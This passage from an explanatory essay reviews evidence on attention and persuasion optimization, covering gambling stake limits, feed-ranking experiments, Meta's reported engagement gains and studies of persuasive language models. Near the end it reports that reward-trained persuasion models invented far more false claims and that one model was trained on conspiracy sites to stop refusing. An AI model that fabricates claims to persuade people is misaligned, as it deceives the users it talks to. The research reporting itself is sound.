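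The limits may still have had an effect, since losses might have risen even more without them. The £5 limit is far above what most people bet. With a house edge of 5 percent, an average loss of 3 pence a spin implies an average stake of about 60 pence. Someone betting £5 every 2.5 seconds at the same house edge would lose £360 an hour on average. The limit therefore constrains only the heaviest play, and the published totals don't show what happened to the people who used to bet above it.

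An official evaluation of policies including the stake limits may be able to answer that. The Gambling Commission expected early findings by the end of 2026.

A better natural experiment may begin in June 2027, when new machines of the type found in British betting shops, arcades and casinos will need time and loss limits and an on-screen display of the player's overall win or loss. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* that existing machines are exempt. Researchers could compare old and new machines in the same venues, although they would have to allow for heavy gamblers choosing the old ones.

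## Short video feeds: platform experiments and time-use records

TikTok, Instagram's Reels and YouTube Shorts play short videos one after another for free, so viewers stop only when they run out of time or lose interest. Slot machine players also have to stop when their money runs out. The companies that run these feeds test changes on millions of people at once. Those tests would be some of the best evidence on how far optimization can raise attention, but the companies publish only fragments of them.

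### How a feed chooses the next video

A feed has to choose one video from billions in a fraction of a second, so it works in stages. The first stage, retrieval, is fast and rough. A model gives every viewer and every video a position in an abstract space, with viewers close to the videos they are likely to watch. The system picks the few thousand videos nearest the viewer and usually adds some that are new or from accounts the viewer follows.

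A larger model then ranks these candidates by predicting what the viewer would do with each one. In 2021 The New York Times reported on an internal TikTok document that gave a simplified formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(watch time) × V(watch time) + P(play) × V(play)

P is a predicted probability, E is a predicted number of seconds, and V is the value the company puts on each outcome. Suppose a second of watching is worth 1 point, a like 50 and a comment 200, and ignore the last term. One video is predicted to hold the viewer for 20 seconds, with a 2 percent chance of a like and a 0.2 percent chance of a comment, so it scores 20 + 1 + 0.4 = 21.4. Another is predicted to hold the viewer for only 14 seconds, but with an 8 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a comment, so it scores 14 + 4 + 2 = 20. If the company doubled the value of a like, the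 second video would rank first, with 24 points to 22.4. The feed's objective therefore depends on values that people at the company choose.

Everything a viewer does in response to a video, including swiping away after one second, becomes training data. The typical TikTok user on Android spends 1 hour and 37 minutes a day in the app, according to Similarweb figures in PPC Land's *Social media reaches 68.7% of global population*. If the average view lasts 20 seconds, that is about 290 reactions a day, or about 20,000 in ten weeks. A persuader who needs a whole conversation to get each reaction could collect far fewer from one person.

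New videos are harder to rank because nobody has reacted to them yet. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now uses a language model to identify the topic and tone of every public Instagram post. Meta (2026) told investors in July that by mid-2026, more than half of the recommended posts in Instagram's main feed were less than a day old.

### Autoplay and endless scrolling

Autoplay starts the next video without a click, and endless scrolling removes the bottom of the page. Both take away moments when viewers once had to decide whether to continue, so they mainly increase exposure without making any video more interesting.

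Schaffner and colleagues (2025) tested autoplay with 76 Netflix users in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*. Those who turned autoplay off watched less per day and had shorter sessions. This suggests that some viewing happens only because stopping takes an action, though the experiment was small and an episode of a series is very different from a 20-second clip.

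In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaches EU law. It cited endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalized feed, and said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children use the app at night. The finding does not estimate how much viewing each feature adds.

In 2024, a badly redacted court complaint by the state of Kentucky revealed the results of TikTok's own test of a tool that prompts teenagers to stop after an hour. Average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. Asking people to stop evidently does very little when they can dismiss the request with a tap. Removing autoplay might do much more, but this test did not include that change.

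### Ranked feeds against chronological ones

Researchers can measure what ranking adds by switching it off for some people. Guess and colleagues (2023) did this with Meta's cooperation in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They studied more than 20,000 volunteers on each of Facebook and Instagram, and gave a random half of them a feed with the newest posts first for three months around the 2020 US election.

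The volunteers were already heavy users. Those who kept Facebook's ranked feed spent 73 percent more time there than the average American user, while those given the chronological feed spent 37 percent more, so chronological order cut time on Facebook by about 21 percent. On Instagram the figures were 107 and 84 percent, a cut of about 11 percent.

These results mean that years of work on ranking had led people to spend about 26 percent more time on Facebook than they would have with the simplest ordering. That is a large gain for a company, but it is modest if ranking is supposed to be the main reason people spend time on a feed. Most of that time seems to have been due to other things, such as the posts themselves and the habit of checking them.

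A more recent experiment on X, formerly Twitter, found a similar result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged.

Ranking probably matters more for short video than either experiment suggests. In 2020 Facebook's feed consisted largely of posts from friends and pages that people had chosen to follow, so their choices had already filtered even the chronological version. A chronological feed of the newest TikTok uploads would be close to a random sample of strangers' videos. The experiments also compared only no ranking with the ranking used at the time, so they cannot show whether better ranking would increase the response further.

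### The gains Meta reports

Meta's quarterly statements to investors are the best public record of what further ranking work has added. The first row of the table comes from Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025), the second from Meta (2025), and the others from Meta's earnings calls in January, April and July 2026. Threads is Meta's text-based rival to X.

| Quarter | Gain that Meta credited to ranking and product changes |
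|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 5% more time on Facebook, 6% on Instagram |
| July to September 2025 | 5% more time on Facebook, 10% on Threads |
| October to December 2025 | 7% more views of Facebook feed and video posts, 20% more time on Threads |
| January to March 2026 | 10% more time on Instagram Reels, 9% more Facebook video time in the US and Canada |
| April to June 2026 | 0.15% more Instagram sessions, from the largest single change to Reels ranking so far |

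If time spent on Facebook rose 5 percent every quarter, it would grow 22 percent in a year and sevenfold in ten years. Someone who now spends 40 minutes a day there would then spend more than four and a half hours. Gains of this size must eventually stop, and the question is whether they have begun to.

The table isn't enough to answer that, because the measure changes almost every quarter and Meta chooses which one to report. A company with dozens of measures can nearly always find one that rose. Meta also doesn't say in these statements whether each gain comes from a randomized test or from comparing one quarter with another.

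The much lower figure in the last row isn't comparable with the others because it measures sessions, or individual visits to the app, and covers a single release, whereas the other rows combine a quarter's work. With that increase, someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would make one extra visit every 67 days. Meta added that the release had a stronger effect on time spent. Visits may be harder to change than minutes, just as hardly any of the changes that Azevedo and colleagues studied on Bing had a detectable effect on long-run engagement.

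Meta (2026) said in April that total video time on Facebook had risen by more than 8 percent in the first quarter, the largest quarterly gain in four years. Three months later, it reported that video time in the second quarter was 9 percent higher than a year earlier. If both figures measure the same thing, the other three quarters of that year combined added only about 1 percent. Seasonal swings could explain part of this. But Meta had credited its ranking work with gains throughout that year, so the individual improvements did not simply build on one another.

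### Are the gains shrinking?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in April 2026 that the company was seeing "an increasing return" on the amount by which it could improve engagement. The total gain may be increasing, but Meta did not publish what the gains cost. If a team doubled its computing budget to go from a 5 percent improvement to a 6 percent one, its total gain would rise but its gain per dollar would fall.

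Growth in the number of ads Meta shows has slowed. Meta (2026) reported in January that impressions rose by 18 percent year on year in the last quarter of 2025. They then rose by 19, 14 and 10 percent in the next three quarters. *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb* (Hutchinson, 2026) calls the latest slowdown a little strange, since Meta had been adding new places for ads. But impressions also depend on the number of users and on how many ads Meta shows each one, so they are a weak measure of attention.

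More direct figures show no slowdown yet. Instagram's time per user was still growing by at least 10 percent a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings* (2026), a summary of Meta's earnings call. Time per user on Threads grew by over 20 percent, but Threads is only a few years old, and newer feeds are easier to improve.

Instagram's growth also seems to have exceeded Meta's own plans. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, lawyers showed Zuckerberg an internal document with milestones for daily time on Instagram. The milestones rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026, or about 5 percent a year. Zuckerberg described them as a check on progress, not goals. Either way, people at Meta with access to all of its experiments apparently expected modest growth and no imminent ceiling.

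### What larger models add

Since 2024, much of the effort has gone into making the ranking models bigger. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), Zhai and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict a user's next action from their history, much as a language model predicts the next word. The largest version had 1.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In a live test, it raised the main engagement measure by 12.4 percent. The models kept improving steadily as the computing power used to train them rose a thousandfold.

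Researchers call a regular relationship of this kind a scaling law. It often takes the form

error = a × compute^(−b)

where a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by 11 percent. An error of 100 falls to 89, then 79, then 71, so every step costs ten times as much as the last and removes slightly less. This is a curve of diminishing returns with no sudden stop.

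*Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that a new idea can change the constants of the curve without changing its form. The paper warns that companies may wrongly reject an idea because it doesn't help a small model. An idea with a better value of the constant b could look useless at small scale and show its advantage only at a much larger one.

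Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts behaviour, but better predictions don't necessarily keep people watching much longer. In *RankMixer* (2025), engineers at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, describe making a ranking model about a hundred times larger. Time in the app rose by roughly 1 percent, or about 36 seconds a day for someone who watches for an hour, and the number of days on which people used it rose by a few tenths of a percent. Gains of this size are worth a great deal of money on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

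One reason to expect this is that ranking is best-of-n selection, so it can only choose from videos that exist. If a company's predictions already correlate 0.5 with quality, even perfect predictions would only double its gain from ranking. To go further, it would need better videos or a larger pool.

The pool of videos improves because creators copy the ones that get recommended. Meta also enlarges it by automatically translating and dubbing videos. By early 2026, more than half a billion people on each of Facebook and Instagram were watching AI-translated videos every week.

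### Where the extra minutes come from

An app can gain viewing time without increasing the total time people spend across apps. Suppose a person uses two rival apps for 60 minutes a day each. Each company tests a better ranking model on a few users and measures a gain of 3 minutes a day, all of it taken from the other app. When both companies launch their new models, the gains cancel out, and the person still spends 60 minutes on each app. Both companies could accurately report such gains every quarter while everyone's total viewing time stayed the same.

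The *Media Nations 2026 UK report* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that people spent an average of 51 minutes a day watching video-sharing platforms at home in 2025, the same as in 2024. But time on YouTube rose by 18 percent, to 41 minutes, so viewing of all the other platforms must have fallen from about 16 minutes to 10. Anyone who saw only YouTube's figures would conclude that video feeds were becoming much more absorbing, even though total viewing time had not changed.

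Much of YouTube's growth also came from television sets, where viewing rose from 9 minutes a day in 2022 to 19 in 2025. That 10-minute rise is larger than the total increase in video-sharing over the same period, which was 8 minutes. Some of this viewing presumably replaced broadcast television.

Guess and colleagues found that people who lost their ranked feed made up some of the time on other apps. In November 2025, US federal judge James Boasberg relied on evidence of this kind when he rejected the government's claim that Meta had an illegal monopoly. People who could not use Facebook or Instagram turned first to TikTok and YouTube, and people who lost access to those turned to Meta's apps. Boasberg also noted that Americans spent only 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends.

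Some of this time may also come from sleep. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) reports that 15 to 24 percent of the time British children aged 8 to 14 spend on YouTube, Snapchat, TikTok and WhatsApp falls between 9pm and 5am. However, only 4 to 10 percent falls after 11pm, and a 14-year-old who watches videos at 9:30pm may not be losing sleep.

People can also do two things at once, so the 1,440 minutes in a day don't strictly limit total media time. S&P Global (2026) found that Britons reported 8.8 hours a day of television, video, listening and gaming in 2025, up from 6.7 in 2021. Few people have nearly nine free hours a day. Much of the increase could be music during work or phone use in front of the television, with the same hour counted in full for each service.

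### Did social media use peak in 2022?

In 2025 the Financial Times argued that people had started to turn away from social media, citing an analysis that the research company GWI carried out for it, covering 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries. In developed countries, average time on social platforms had fallen by almost 10 percent since 2022, to 2 hours and 20 minutes a day at the end of 2024. The fall was steepest among teenagers and people in their twenties, who had been the heaviest users. Use followed a smooth curve over more than a decade, so the end of pandemic lockdowns did not seem to explain the decline. *Has social media finally peaked* (2025), The Irish Times' reprint of the article, notes that North America was the exception, with use still rising there.

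S&P Global (2025) reported almost the reverse from a survey of Americans. Average use had fallen since 2023, while use by the youngest adults had grown.

| Source | Who and what | Period | Daily time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWI | People aged 16 and over in developed countries, social media | 2022 to end of 2024 | Down almost 10%, to 2 h 20 min |
| S&P Global | US adults, social media | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 2.7 to 2.4 hours |
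| S&P Global | US Generation Z adults, social media | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 4.5 to 5.1 hours |
| Ofcom | UK, video-sharing platforms at home | 2022 to 2025 | 43 to 51 minutes, flat since 2024 |
| Ofcom | UK adults, everything online | 2024 to 2025 | Up 10 minutes, to 4 h 30 min |

The last row comes from Reuters' *Britons watch YouTube for 51 minutes a day, regulator Ofcom says* (2025). That row covers all online activity, including email and shopping, so it is only a rough check on the other rows.

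The American survey and the Financial Times can both be right about their own data, since they cover different years and use different questions. But they differ on which age group is cutting down and on which way the United States is heading, so neither is a firm basis for claims that young people are losing interest. Both also rely on people's own estimates, which are often badly wrong when compared with phone records.

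The definition of social media is also becoming less clear. A person who spends an hour on Reels without seeing a friend's post might call it watching videos. DataReportal's *Digital 2023 Deep-Dive* (2023) put worldwide social media use at just over two and a half hours a day. The series' 2026 edition again gives more than two and a half hours, but for social and video platforms together. Women aged 16 to 24 spend the most, at 3 hours and 40 minutes, according to AAP's *Digital 2026*.

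A decline in reported social media use between 2022 and 2024 is therefore plausible for many rich countries outside North America, but it is not good evidence of a ceiling on short video. Viewing of video platforms in Britain grew over the same years, and Instagram use grew by 10 percent or more during 2026, after the Financial Times data end, according to Meta's records. Total use can also fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of the content, such as school phone bans or a return to offices. To trace a response curve, researchers would need to vary the feed while holding such factors constant.

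### Habit, self-control and paid breaks

Time spent doesn't show whether people wanted to spend it. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tried to separate wanted from unwanted use in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. An app on the participants' phones recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Use should have returned to normal at once if people had been responding only to the money, so the persistence suggests that use is partly a habit, in which each day's viewing makes the next day's more likely.

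Another group could set daily time limits for themselves, with no reward, and used the apps 22 minutes less per day over twelve weeks. A person with perfect self-control would have no reason to set a limit, so setting one suggests that people expected to watch more than they wanted to.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use. That means people would use the apps 31 percent less if they could stick to the amount they would choose in advance. The figure depends on the model, and the experiment took place in 2020 and left out TikTok. Nobody seems to have repeated it regularly. Doing so would help show whether feeds are getting better at holding people against their own wishes, because the share should then be rising.

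Nearly a third of use was unwanted, which is a lot of time. But a payment well below the minimum wage removed more than a third of all use, so the apps' hold on most people was weak compared with a serious addiction. The averages could again hide a small group who hardly responded to the payment.

Longer breaks have similar effects. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, which freed about an hour a day. Participants spent less time online overall and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. After the payments stopped, they still used Facebook less than the control group.

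Some use depends on other people more than on the feed. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if everyone else stayed, but students would pay $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, leave. Time that people spend on an app because their friends are there shouldn't be attributed to a better ranking model.

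Habit also affects how to read the companies' tests. If a better feed makes people return more often, and returning strengthens the habit, the full gain will take weeks or months to appear, and a two-week test will underestimate it. A short test can also overestimate the gain if a change attracts people at first and annoys them later.

### Do viewers get tired of optimized feeds?

Facebook has found at least one case in which users' annoyance showed up only in a long test. In 2022 its analysts described an experiment in which some users received far fewer notifications. These users visited less at first, but over about a year they recovered and ended up using Facebook more than people who received the usual number. If Facebook had stopped the test after a few weeks, it would have kept sending too many notifications. Use rose with the number of notifications up to a point and then fell, and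 the peak was at a lower number than short tests suggested.

Individual videos may be less prone to this problem. Tinbergen's gull chicks lost interest in the red-spotted head because they saw it repeatedly, whereas a feed can replace a dull video in a second and use the swipe to choose later ones. Ranking systems also limit how many similar videos appear in a row. People could still tire of watching short videos altogether, even if the videos vary.

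According to GWI data, the share of people who say they use social media for sociable reasons, such as keeping up with friends or getting to know strangers, has fallen by more than a quarter since 2014, while more people now open the apps to fill spare time. The Financial Times takes this as evidence that the platforms have driven people away by degrading the experience. But the change in motives is as consistent with a rise in viewing as with a fall, because someone who is bored and opens an app out of habit may well watch for longer than someone who came to see a friend's photographs.

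Instagram and Facebook now let people type instructions about what they want to see. Meta reports that over 80 percent of those who engage with Facebook's version keep using it, but did not say how many people that is or whether they watch more or less afterwards.

### Feeds of AI-generated video

In September 2025 Meta announced Vibes and OpenAI announced Sora, both feeds of short videos made by AI. Such feeds could in principle escape the main limit on ranking, which is that it can only choose from what people have uploaded. A system that generates videos can make one, measure how long someone watches, and produce variations on the videos that were watched longest. As with the charity's letters, building on each winner could increase viewing time far more than choosing among independent drafts, provided that good videos are not much harder to improve than mediocre ones.

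In July 2026, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that new image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to posts from friends and creators.

The public evidence so far is thin. Soon after the launch of Vibes, Meta's management said retention looked good and use was growing every week, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates*. But nearly every new app from a company with billions of users grows in its first weeks. Meta also said that the number of people generating images or video with its assistant each day had tripled over the year to the end of 2025, but that figure counts people who make media and doesn't measure how long anyone watches it.

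OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the Sora app, about six months after its launch. This counts against the idea that a feed of AI video is automatically more absorbing than a human one, although the high cost of generating video may have mattered more than a lack of viewers. Sora also mostly showed people videos that other users had requested, so it did not test the more worrying possibility of a system that makes each video for one viewer and learns from every swipe.

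The Financial Times article linked the decline in social media use to AI "slop", its term for mass-produced synthetic content. The dates do not fit this explanation well, because the decline the article describes began in 2022 and the data end nine months before either feed appeared. A better test would replace a random share of the videos in an ordinary feed with AI-generated ones, keep the ranking the same, and follow the viewers for a year. Meta could easily run this experiment and may already have.

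## Persuasion experiments: what scale and training add

Meta and TikTok publish little about their tests, but university and government researchers have published large experiments on persuasion by language models. They have tried to make models more persuasive by making them bigger, training them further, changing their instructions, and telling them about the person they are talking to.

### Single messages from larger models

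*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how a language model's size affects the persuasiveness of messages of 150 to 250 words. In April and May 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read one message about a policy issue, or none, and then asked how far they agreed with the position the messages argued for. The ten issues included assisted suicide and border restrictions.

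Most of the messages came from 24 language models. Twenty-two were open models, which anyone can download and retrain, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained all 22 on the same 10,000 examples of following instructions, so that differences in post-training would not distort the effect of size. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, leading commercial models at the time.

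A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. On a log-linear fit, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points. The researchers assumed that the two commercial models had 300 billion parameters each, which on this fit should make them almost 5 points more persuasive than a model with 7 billion. But neither was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model of that smaller size. Although comparisons between individual models are noisy, this one suggests that returns shrink even faster than the log-linear fit predicts.

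In the 2024 preprint of this study, Hackenburg and colleagues relied on the log-linear curve and inferred an "imminent ceiling". Before publication, they compared five curves on the same data by leaving out one language model at a time and checking how well each curve predicted that model's result.

| Curve | Levels off? | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Yes | 1.39 |
| Log-logistic | Yes | 1.40 |
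| Log-linear | No | 1.47 |
| Power law | No | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | Yes | 3.17 |

Two curves that level off fit best, but only by a little, and a third fit much worse than the rest. Predictions depend heavily on which curve is used. On the log-logistic curve, which fit best by another measure, a model 100 times larger than the assumed 300 billion parameters would gain only 1.25 points, compared with perhaps 5 on the power law.

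The researchers attribute the advantage of larger models to more reliably coherent, on-topic text. They base this on a score from 0 to 3, which gave a message one point each for being readable, staying on topic and arguing for the correct side. Models that averaged 2 or less persuaded nobody. Length, vocabulary, readability, and moral or emotional language did not predict how persuasive a model was. After the researchers adjusted for the score, size no longer made a significant difference, but something else that improves along with the score could explain the larger models' advantage.

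The returns to model size also differed by issue. Messages about affirmative action had small effects, and larger models soon added little, while messages about veterans' healthcare had larger effects that kept growing for longer. The proportional gains could still be similar, since adding half a point to a small effect may be the same percentage increase as adding a whole point to a large one.

The researchers put the ceiling for this kind of message at about 12 points, but warn that it could be higher for models trained to persuade. Readers also couldn't reply, so the model couldn't answer objections.

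### Conversations with larger models

Hackenburg and colleagues addressed both limitations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments in the UK with 76,977 participants. Some people took part more than once, so the number of different people was 42,357. Most participants talked with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

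Conversation was more effective than a single message. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more than the message did. Between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained a month later.

This time the researchers measured size by compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.07 to 2.13. Among the open models, which the researchers had post-trained identically, the same increase added 1.83 points.

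Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimate was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The experiment therefore found no reliable benefit from size among these models, but did not rule one out. The four commercial models in the last experiment show why a pattern is hard to see. Their compute figures are outside estimates.

| Model | Compute relative to GPT-4o | Effect on opinion (points) |
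|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 5.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | about 12 | 9.05 |

The most persuasive of the four was one of the two smallest. These figures compare each model with the control group. When the two versions of GPT-4o are compared directly, the newer one is 3.50 points more persuasive, although they apparently differed only in post-training. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get the same gain from scale. OpenAI keeps its training methods secret, so we can't tell from the experiment which change made the difference.

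### Extending the line to 100 times more compute

The fitted line puts the most capable models of the time at 10.6 points. Ten times as much compute would bring this to 12.2, and 100 times as much to 13.8. Counting only the uncertainty in the slope, the gain from the hundredfold increase would be between 2.1 and 4.3 points. If the line continued that far, reaching 20 points would take roughly 800,000 times as much compute.

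Nothing in the data shows that it would. Hackenburg and colleagues also fitted a flexible curve, but kept the straight line because the curve did not predict results significantly better. As with the charity's letters, though, a curve with a ceiling could fit about as well. The second row below is an invented example, a sigmoid Emax curve with a ceiling of 16 points and the same height and slope as the fitted line at the frontier.

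| Compute relative to the frontier | 1/1,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted line (points) | 5.8 | 10.6 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.0 | 20.1 |
| Curve with a ceiling of 16 (points) | 5.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 15.5 |

The two curves never differ by more than 0.4 points across the tested range, a 64,000-fold difference in compute. Post-training alone produced a gap nearly nine times as large between two versions of GPT-4o. Even at 100 times the compute, a perfect measurement would show the two curves only about half a point apart.

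The data are also weakest where a plateau would first appear. The largest model that the researchers could train in their standard way used about as much compute as GPT-4o. Above that, they had only GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, so they could not distinguish a plateau caused by scale from one caused by the two companies choosing less persuasive post-training.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the line describes how persuasion increased until then and doesn't show where current models fall.

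### Training a model to persuade

The second experiment tested two kinds of training aimed directly at persuasion. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The other used the reward model described at the start to choose among 12 candidate replies.

Imitation added 0.26 points to the open models' effect, a difference that could easily be chance. The reward model added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3, an increase of about a third. It raised the smallest open model, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had used roughly 50 times as much compute. A small group that could not afford to train a frontier model could therefore match the persuasiveness of one from the previous year, if it had the data to build a reward model.

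The same method did much less for commercial models. It had no detectable effect in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, which used 20 candidates. The weighted average gain was 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8. The extra candidates probably explain little of the difference between the experiments, since going from 12 to 20 should raise the expected gain by only about 15 percent.

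These gains may understate what selection can do. The reward model only compared replies written under the same instructions, so it could not choose between strategies such as telling a story and citing statistics. Hackenburg and colleagues expect selection across strategies to work better because the candidates would vary more.

### Instructions and personal details

The researchers also gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. The basic version only instructed the model to be as persuasive as it could. Others instructed it to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or draw out the listener's views before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing.

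The most effective instructions were to provide plenty of facts and evidence. They produced an effect of 10.60 points, 27 percent more than the 8.34 points for the basic version. The next best set beat the basic version by 1.37 points, while moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than no strategy. Moral appeals and deep canvassing may still work well for human persuaders, since people might not believe a machine cares about their values or wants to listen.

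Personalization made the model only slightly more persuasive. In some conversations, researchers gave the model the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. More elaborate versions added information such as age, education and political party, and used it in fine-tuning or in the reward model. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point.

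Smaller studies had already suggested that personalization adds little. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant difference between tailored and untailored messages from GPT-4. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for either tailored messages or interaction over a generic message, whereas the British experiments found a large advantage for interaction. The British experiments were big enough to detect an effect of personalization and to show that it is small.

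The small effect suggests that most people find much the same arguments convincing. But the models had only a questionnaire's worth of information about each person. An employer, spouse or long-term chatbot has far more, and these experiments did not test how much that would help a persuader.

### The estimated maximum

Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated how far opinions would move if a persuader combined the most effective model, training, instructions and personalization. They trained a program to predict the average change in opinion for each combination of these factors, and applied it to conversations it had not seen. They then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured how far the participants' opinions had actually moved.

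The average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. The researchers selected by predicted effect rather than observed effect, so luck should not have inflated the 15.9-point figure as it inflates the measured effects of winning variants in A/B tests.

The effect was even larger among people who initially disagreed with the model's position, at 26.5 points in the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues and 26.1 in the accepted manuscript of the published paper. Both versions describe it as 74.3 percent above an average of 15.2, which comes to 26.5, so 26.1 may be a misprint. The effect is probably larger partly because people who disagree have more room to move on the scale.

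The 15.9 points is an estimated maximum for the best mix of the options the researchers tested, in one conversation of a few minutes. It is not a ceiling, because a better reward model, a newer language model or a set of instructions beyond the eight tested could each raise it.

The figure is more useful as a lower limit, since the ceiling for a short political conversation with paid British volunteers must be at least about 16 points. The volunteers could leave after two turns, so people required to stay longer might have been persuaded more. But people outside a paid study might leave much sooner.

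### Newer training results

Two later papers tested more extensive training, with mixed results. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 8 billion parameters in three stages. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasive text. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimization, training it on pairs of arguments to favour the more persuasive one.

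The 835 American participants each read texts on ten issues. The second stage raised the average change in opinion from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale, a gain of 73 percent. The third raised it only to 0.185. This suggests the method was nearing its limit, but the experiment was too small to be sure. The published averages imply that the third stage could have raised the average change by as much as a third or lowered it by a quarter. The third stage also used the same set of arguments as the second, so there may have been little left to learn from them.

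Imitation therefore worked in this study and preference training did not, whereas in the British experiments the reward model worked and imitation had no effect. A likely reason is that the models started with different abilities. A model just trained on conspiracy websites may write poor arguments, and training on good ones may only have restored its ability to do the task. The British models could already argue competently before imitation training on persuasive conversations. The comparison with GPT-4 is also puzzling, because its personalized texts did no better than neutral ones, contrary to most other research.

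The second paper, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward depended only on how far the listener's belief moved. Against a stubborn listener, training raised one model's average effect from 0.49 to 0.86 and a larger model's from 0.37 to 0.86. The listeners were apparently simulated, so these gains may not carry over to people. Both models reached the same level from different starting points, which could mean that the simulated listener had its own ceiling.

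The training also made the models less honest. In one set of test cases, they invented about one claim per game at first and more than six after 100 rounds. Models trained on stubborn listeners lied more than models trained on neutral ones. Nobody had told the models to lie, but the reward did not penalize it.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The British experiments found a similar problem in conversations with real people. Hackenburg and colleagues used one language model to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and another with web access to rate their accuracy from 0 to 100. The ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81 percent of claims met that threshold.

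Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o | +3.50 | Down 12.5 points |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | Down 2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (may be chance) | Up 4.9 points |

The instructions to use facts also reduced accuracy. With them, 62 percent of claims by the newer GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. In the 500 conversations used to estimate the maximum, models made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

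The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. In one test, researchers told a large open model to make up information. Its claims became slightly less accurate, and it was no more persuasive than the same model told to use real facts. Across all the experiments, inaccurate claims did not predict a larger effect once the analysis adjusted for the total number of claims. The models probably made more mistakes because they were producing so many factual claims.

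If that is right, a more knowledgeable model could be just as persuasive without the errors, at least on ordinary political questions, where both sides have plenty of true facts to cite, more than someone arguing for a false conclusion would have.

### Promoting and reducing belief in conspiracies

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues studied that harder case in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. A separate check classified 91 percent of the theories in the first three experiments as false and 2 percent as true.

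The table shows the average change in belief. There was no control group, but earlier studies of this kind found almost no change among people who discussed something unrelated.

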